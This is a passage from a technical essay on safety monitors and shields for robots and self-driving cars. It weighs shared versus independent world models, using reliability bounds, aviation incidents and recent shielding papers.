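An engineer doesn't know either probability exactly, and doubts about them may be correlated. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the safety requirements well or misunderstood them. If they understood them well, A fails with probability 0.0002 and B is imperfect with probability 0.002. If they misunderstood them, the probabilities are 0.0018 and 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, and multiplying them gives 1 in 100,000, but the average of the products is about 1.6 in 100,000.

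Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, such as a mistaken requirement. They assume that such a fault makes the system fail every time, so the bound becomes approximately

C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and cautious value for C, which doubles the bound in their example to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving either channel cannot bring the total below C. If a robot's monitor shares a distance sensor with the learned layers, C would also have to include faults in that sensor and could be much larger.

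Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, avoid estimating the dependence between the doubts by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If an assessor is 95 percent confident that A's failure probability is below 10⁻⁵ and 95 percent confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻², the assessor can be at least 90 percent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁷.

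With 10 percent of doubt remaining, Littlewood and Povyakalo can guarantee from the same two statements only that the system's expected failure probability is at most about 0.05, because the statements allow a 5 percent chance that both channels are hopeless. If the assessor is also certain that A fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000 and that B's probability of imperfection is at most 0.1, the bound falls to 10⁻⁵. A safety argument for a robot therefore needs firm limits on how bad each channel could be, as well as good estimates of how bad it probably is.

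Evidence for perfection is difficult to obtain by testing. A long series of successes could mean that B is perfect or that it fails extremely rarely. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below some tiny number ε. The bound then becomes

ε × P(B is quasi-perfect) + P(A fails) × P(B is not quasi-perfect)

With the earlier numbers and an ε of 1 in a million, the result is about 1.1 in 100,000, so the weaker requirement makes it only slightly worse. With an ε of 1 in 10,000, it would be about 11 in 100,000.

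*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that a long run of successes may also occur because the tests are so strongly correlated that they all have the same result. For example, a thousand successful stops on dry roads may provide little more evidence about stopping on wet roads than one such stop.

### Perfect relative to what?

A proof can show that a monitor follows its specification. If the specification contains the learned braking rate of 6 m/s², the proof guarantees that the monitor will require a stopping distance of 12 m at 12 m/s, even on a wet road where the car needs 24 m. The monitor is perfect relative to the model but certainly imperfect as a safety channel on real roads, so the second factor in Littlewood and Rushby's bound is 1 and the bound gives no credit for the monitor.

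Littlewood and Rushby describe a monitor that worked as specified but made an emergency worse. In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. The monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. This triggered an automatic reset that temporarily blanked the main cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

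They conclude that how well a monitored property matches the real danger varies from one demand to another, so engineers should measure the match as a reliability and not include it in a claim of perfection. This applies to the worst-case layer too, because its arithmetic may be perfect but its assumption of 2.5 m/s² fails on ice. The claim of perfection is more plausible for a delivery robot that works only indoors on floors its operator has tested.

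Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring properties that come directly from the system's safety argument, because requirements for individual components often contain the mistakes that cause accidents. For the robot, "always able to stop before the stairs" is a better property to monitor than "follows the planned speed", provided the monitor calculates the stopping distance without using the world model.

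### False alarms and disagreements

Making layers more independent usually increases false alarms in a stack where any layer can stop the robot. If three layers each block 5 percent of safe actions, and they all block the same ones, the stack blocks 5 percent. If their false alarms are independent, the stack blocks 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

The golf cart's distance measurements varied so much that it sometimes braked for an object at a safe, fixed distance. After a single brake signal, it had to stop completely before it could accelerate again. Bloomfield and colleagues report a proposal to brake only after several signals in a row, which would reduce false alarms but delay braking for real hazards. At 12 m/s, with ten checks per second, waiting for the third signal adds 2.4 m to the distance travelled before braking.

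Voting is another way to reduce false alarms. If two of three independent layers have to refuse an action before the robot stops, the share of safe actions refused falls to about 0.7 percent. But if each layer misses 1 danger in 100, joint misses rise from 1 to about 300 in a million. When two of the layers share a world model, voting can be even worse. On the wet road, the shield and the barrier function would outvote the worst-case layer, which was right, and the car would crash.

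With only two channels, there is no majority, so an engineer must decide which to trust. An incident with an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how this decision can undo the benefit of a separate monitor. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that the system rated healthier could not transmit its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the flight warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. The investigators recommended letting the device always trigger the warning.

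### Computing time and proof work

Some of these remedies need very little computing. The worst-case layer evaluates one short formula. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the adaptive shield took less than 15 percent of training time, most of it for inference. Proving the shield safe also took human effort. Of the 32 statements to prove, 27 needed at most trivial human guidance, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. Someone also has to write the model, which requires skills that many robotics teams lack.

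The shield by Kwon and colleagues, which compares many predicted actions, increased each episode's running time by about 5 to 45 percent, depending on the robot and the task. It performed the full check on only 7 to 29 percent of steps. A complete second world model would probably require more computation, since it has to encode every observation and make its own predictions.

### A backup that does not depend on the faulty model

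A layer that correctly rejects an action still needs a safe backup. Full braking suits the worst-case layer because it requires no prediction and the layer has already reserved enough distance to stop. The proofs by Feng and colleagues also cover the backup, since they must show that every state the shield allows has at least one permitted action.

The shield by Kwon and colleagues has no separate backup. If none of the sampled actions passes the check, the robot takes the one with the best score. That score comes from the same predictions as the check, and the policy that proposed the action uses the same weights. Backup policies trained inside a world model have the same weakness.

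Stopping is not always safe. If a robot arm freezes while holding a pan of wax over a hotplate, the wax overheats. A fixed rule to lift the pan would not need a world model, but someone has to design and test one for every task. If the system also keeps its learned backup policy, the fixed rule and the policy can interfere with each other. For example, a car steering around an obstacle may skid if a simple monitor suddenly applies full braking. Engineers therefore have to decide which backup takes priority and test the handover at speeds where the car could skid.

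## Is it better to use several models or to check one shared model thoroughly?

Separate models, sensors and backup policies add expense, computing time or false alarms. Some safety engineers would rather use a single model for every layer and put their effort into checking it as thoroughly as they can.

### The case for one model

Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, divide the safety argument for a self-driving car into two claims. One is that the car's model matches the world, and the other is that the car's actions are safe if the model is right. The model is a description of the car's surroundings, such as a list of nearby vehicles and pedestrians with their positions, speeds and likely intentions. They consider the claim about actions manageable, because ordinary software can check a plan against the model even if a neural network produced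 the plan. Most of the difficulty is then in showing that the model matches the world.

A monitor needs a model too, and Jha and colleagues compare two ways to supply one. An independent monitor, such as an emergency brake that reacts to radar, uses its own sensors and largely ignores the car's plan. They endorse such monitors for last-second protection and for checking that the car is in conditions it was designed for, such as a freeway in daylight. But ignoring the plan can do harm. For example, if the car moves over to give a cyclist more room, a lane-keeping monitor could steer it back toward the cyclist.

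For overall safety they prefer an integrated monitor, which examines the plan several steps ahead and so needs a model close to the main system's. They argue for sharing the main model by ruling out a separate one. A separate model built with conventional software will probably be less accurate than the main one and cause false alarms. If it is just as accurate, the main system might as well use it. A separate model built with machine learning is as hard to verify as the main one, and it will probably receive less development and testing. They conclude that the monitor should use the main model, or a "shadow" version built from much the same sensors and software.

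### Keeping the shared model accurate

The model does not have to be exact. Jha and colleagues require it to be "safely approximate", meaning that any action safe in the model is also safe in the world. Some safe actions may look dangerous in the model. Alshiekh and colleagues require the same of the simplified description of the environment that their shields use.

Most perception software works from sensor data to objects. Jha and colleagues propose to reverse this, using a method called predictive processing:

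1. The model predicts what each sensor's software should report next, such as where the lane markings will appear.
2. The sensor's software looks there and returns the difference between prediction and observation.
3. A small difference leads to a small correction of the model.
4. A large difference counts as a surprise. A slower level of software, which can reason with general knowledge, then adjusts the sensors, the model or the car's situation.

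If the sun dazzles the cameras, for example, the car might change lanes to drive in the shade of a truck.

The slower level is also meant to prevent surprises. When a truck blocks the view, it can add a low-probability "ghost" vehicle behind the truck, so that the car avoids actions that would be dangerous if the vehicle were real. A mistake here only makes the car more cautious. Jha and colleagues claim the same for the slower level's other reasoning, but that seems too generous. In one of their examples, a camera reports a bicycle on a freeway where it had earlier seen a van. Because freeways ban bicycles, the software infers that the bicycle is a picture painted on the van. If the earlier sighting was wrong and someone is cycling there, the same inference would remove a danger from the model.

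Jha and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their scheme. If the perception software cannot detect red cars, the model contains no red cars and predicts none, and the sensors report none, so the prediction error stays small until the collision. To find such faults before deployment, they would generate scenes in a simulator, have the perception software build a model of each one, and compare that model with the original scene. They think a few million simulated miles, some in rain and fog, could provide reasonable assurance. In slides with the same title, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022) state that the continuous check assumes faults in interpreting sensor data are independent, rare and localized. They add that the approach still needs experimental validation.

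The simulator comparison also requires a model that people can read. Jha and colleagues rule out a model expressed only in learned latent variables, because safety rules concern things like pedestrians. This is a problem for latent safety filters. An engineer could train networks to read positions and velocities out of the latent, but in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's tests such networks recovered velocities less well than positions. The scheme also mainly checks what is around the car, so an error about how the car will brake produces no surprise until the car brakes.

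### A shield that shares its model on purpose

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses one learned dynamics model both to train the agent on simulated trajectories and to check its actions in the shield. The model is a set of Gaussian processes, so each prediction comes with a variance. Like Bastani's shield, the shield simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and switches to the backup policy if the simulation does not end safely. It also computes an ellipsoid around each predicted state, meant to contain the true state with a probability such as 99.99 percent. It accepts the action only if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one lies inside a smaller region where the backup policy can keep the system indefinitely.

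The ellipsoids grow where data are scarce, which makes the shield more cautious there. They can also be computed directly from a formula, without random sampling. With sampling, the shield would need about 46,000 simulated futures per action to check for a risk of 1 in 10,000 with 99 percent confidence.

The safety proof adds up the risk of each step. In six of the ten test tasks, the bound on the probability of a safe run is 0.98, which corresponds to a risk of 0.0001 per step over 200 steps. Two longer tasks have a bound of 0.90 and two others 0.99. The proof relies on these assumptions:

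- The backup policy really does keep the system inside its region, and every run starts there.
- The real dynamics are smooth enough that a small change in state or action has a limited effect on the next state.
- The model's variance is large enough, with high probability, to cover its actual errors.
- The predicted states follow a nearly normal distribution.

By the end of training, the measured safety rate was 1.000 in all ten tasks, averaged over five training runs. This is consistent with the bounds, but safety violations occurred earlier, while the model's variance was still poorly calibrated. The assumption of normality is also doubtful in the tasks with obstacles, where the predictions failed a normality test at each of the last nine or ten of 20 steps. The test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect slight departures from normality, so the departures may matter little in practice.

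A robot can also have a perfect safety rate and still be useless. In the hardest task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. The region where the backup policy could hold it steady was so small that the shield intervened at every step. Although the robot never fell, its learned policy had no chance to act.

The design has a policy, a shield and a measure of uncertainty, but it is best counted as one safety layer with an error margin. If the Gaussian processes make a wrong prediction about an action with low variance, the agent may learn to propose that action and the shield will accept it. A wider ellipsoid makes the shield stricter but adds no evidence about whether the prediction is right. Goodall and Belardinelli computed the backup policy in advance from the known dynamics of each task instead of the learned model, but it takes over only when the check based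 on the learned model rejects an action. The margin may still be enough if the system's dynamics stay the same and the variance is well calibrated.

### The case for several models

Two 2026 surveys recommend more separation between safety layers. Wang and colleagues write that safeguards should rest on partly independent observations, models and authority to act, so that one corrupted sensor, map or learned component cannot defeat every layer. A safety filter that reads the planner's corrupted camera stream or latent can repeat the planner's mistake. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* reaches a similar conclusion by studying attacks. When a world model serves as the safety checker, a confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action look certified. A monitor that depends on the same model may share its corrupted state, dynamics or uncertainty estimate. Of these, the uncertainty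 estimate is the one relevant to Goodall and Belardinelli's shield, because the shield's margin comes from the model it is supposed to guard against.

These arguments concern how errors spread, and they do not establish how much independence a second model would bring. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, agree that if the perception software misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from the shared model and no check based on that model can help. But they call it naive to multiply the failure rates of two different systems, because some scenes are hard for both. One example is a San Francisco accident in which a human-driven car struck a pedestrian, who ended up beneath a self-driving car. They doubt that any training set would have included such a scene.

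They compare several designs by whether engineers could assemble convincing evidence of safety, which they call assurance. The table gives their verdicts on five.

| Design | Can engineers assure it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor uses the main system's model | No | An object missing from the model is missing from the check |
| Monitor has its own learned model | No | Either model could be the wrong one |
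| Different perception systems feed one shared model | Weakly | Some scenes are hard for all of them |
| Simple backup monitor without machine learning | Yes, if it covers the hazards | Abrupt and possibly frequent interventions |
| Different perception systems, one shared model and a simple backup | Yes, if the backup covers the hazards | Dangers that only the shared model can represent |

Bloomfield and Rushby consider a second learned model, used only by the monitor, no better than a shared one. They would rather have different perception systems contribute to a single model. Predictive processing offers a principled way to combine them.

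Combining several models badly can waste the advantage of having them. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it never predicted correctly where she was going. The fault was in the single tracker that all three kinds of sensor fed. Jha and colleagues take the crash to show why a model should accumulate evidence over time and not change abruptly with each new reading. The crash also shows that the software that merges several sources is itself a shared part.

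### What the choice depends on

A second model is worth adding if it avoids enough of the first one's errors to make up for any loss of quality. Suppose a team has enough recordings to train one model that makes optimistic errors on 5 of every 1,000 dangerous actions. If the team splits the recordings between two models, each makes such errors on 10 in 1,000. Suppose also that an action gets through only if both models are wrong about it. If the second model repeats 70 percent of the first one's errors, 7 in 1,000 dangerous actions get through, which is worse than the single model's 5. At 30 percent, 3 get through, so two models are better. The break-even point is 50 percent because splitting the recordings doubled each model's error rate.

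This arithmetic supports Jha and colleagues' case for sharing one model when the alternative is a second learned model of the same kind, which is likely to repeat most errors that come from gaps in the data. It does not support sharing when the alternative is a distance sensor with a fixed braking rule, because that monitor has different blind spots and leaves all the recordings for training the main model.

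The choice also depends on how well engineers can bound the model's error. On a factory floor where the surface and the loads hardly vary, they can measure the error, add a margin and let all the layers share the model. On public roads, the largest error may occur in conditions that nobody recorded, so a margin based on the recorded errors may be far too small. The shared model's own uncertainty estimate can also stay low in those conditions.

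An independent monitor is the better choice for simple hazards. A flight of stairs doesn't move, so the monitor needs only a distance and a speed to decide when to brake. Other hazards require predictions about things the monitor cannot yet detect. Suppose a car that can brake at 6 m/s² is driving at 15 m/s when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck 12 m ahead. Even if an independent emergency brake reacts instantly, the car hits the pedestrian at 9 m/s. A planner that had included a possible pedestrian in its model could have slowed the car to 11 m/s beforehand, and the car would then have stopped in about 10 m.

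Even for ordinary collisions, simple monitors have gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing against sideways collisions at intersections. They also mention dozens of reports of robotaxis obstructing emergency crews in San Francisco, a problem that no collision monitor would detect.

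How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens when the machine stops. A monitor that checks ten actions per second and blocks 1 safe action in 10,000 will intervene about every 17 minutes. A delivery robot in a corridor loses a few seconds each time, but a car that brakes hard on a freeway that often will eventually cause the kind of accident the monitor is meant to prevent. The more harm a false alarm does, the stronger the case for a monitor that shares the main system's detailed model, or for one that acts only at the last moment.

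### Combining the two

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer designs that keep the shared model but do not base the whole safety argument on it. They take the idea from nuclear power plants, which usually have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system with the strongest evidence behind it. The main benefit of the limitation system is fewer emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

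In a car, the main system and an integrated safety monitor could share a model, with a simple emergency brake as backup. Suppose the main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would treat the object as an unknown obstacle and stop the car abruptly. A safety monitor that also treats it as unknown, but looks further ahead, can change lanes before the brake has to act. The shared model has a smaller role here than Jha and colleagues gave it in 2020. It is meant to make emergencies rare, while the claim that the car is safe rests mainly on the simple brake.

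Checking the shared model is still worthwhile because the backup covers only some dangers. Suppose errors in the model let through 9,000 of every million dangerous actions, and 5,400 of these would lead to a collision that a simple brake can detect. If the brake stops 98 percent of the 5,400, it misses 108. It cannot detect the other 3,600, so 3,708 dangerous actions still get through. Halving the model's errors without adding a brake would leave 4,500. Doing both would leave 1,854, if the mix of dangers stays the same. Of these, 1,800 involve dangers that only the shared model could have revealed, so a better brake would hardly reduce the total, but a more accurate model would.

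Several specialized backups can widen the coverage. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest one for dense traffic that pairs radar with emergency braking, and another for highways that pairs longer-range cameras with speed control. A separate detector would choose between them. Every backup would depend on that detector, so it needs strong evidence that it is reliable, though recognizing a highway is much easier than recognizing everything on it.

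Engineers can also change the task so that a simple monitor is enough. A driverless shuttle bus that shares the road with pedestrians needs sophisticated perception, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a shuttle on its own track doesn't need it. For the delivery robot, a gate across the stairs might improve safety more than another layer of software.
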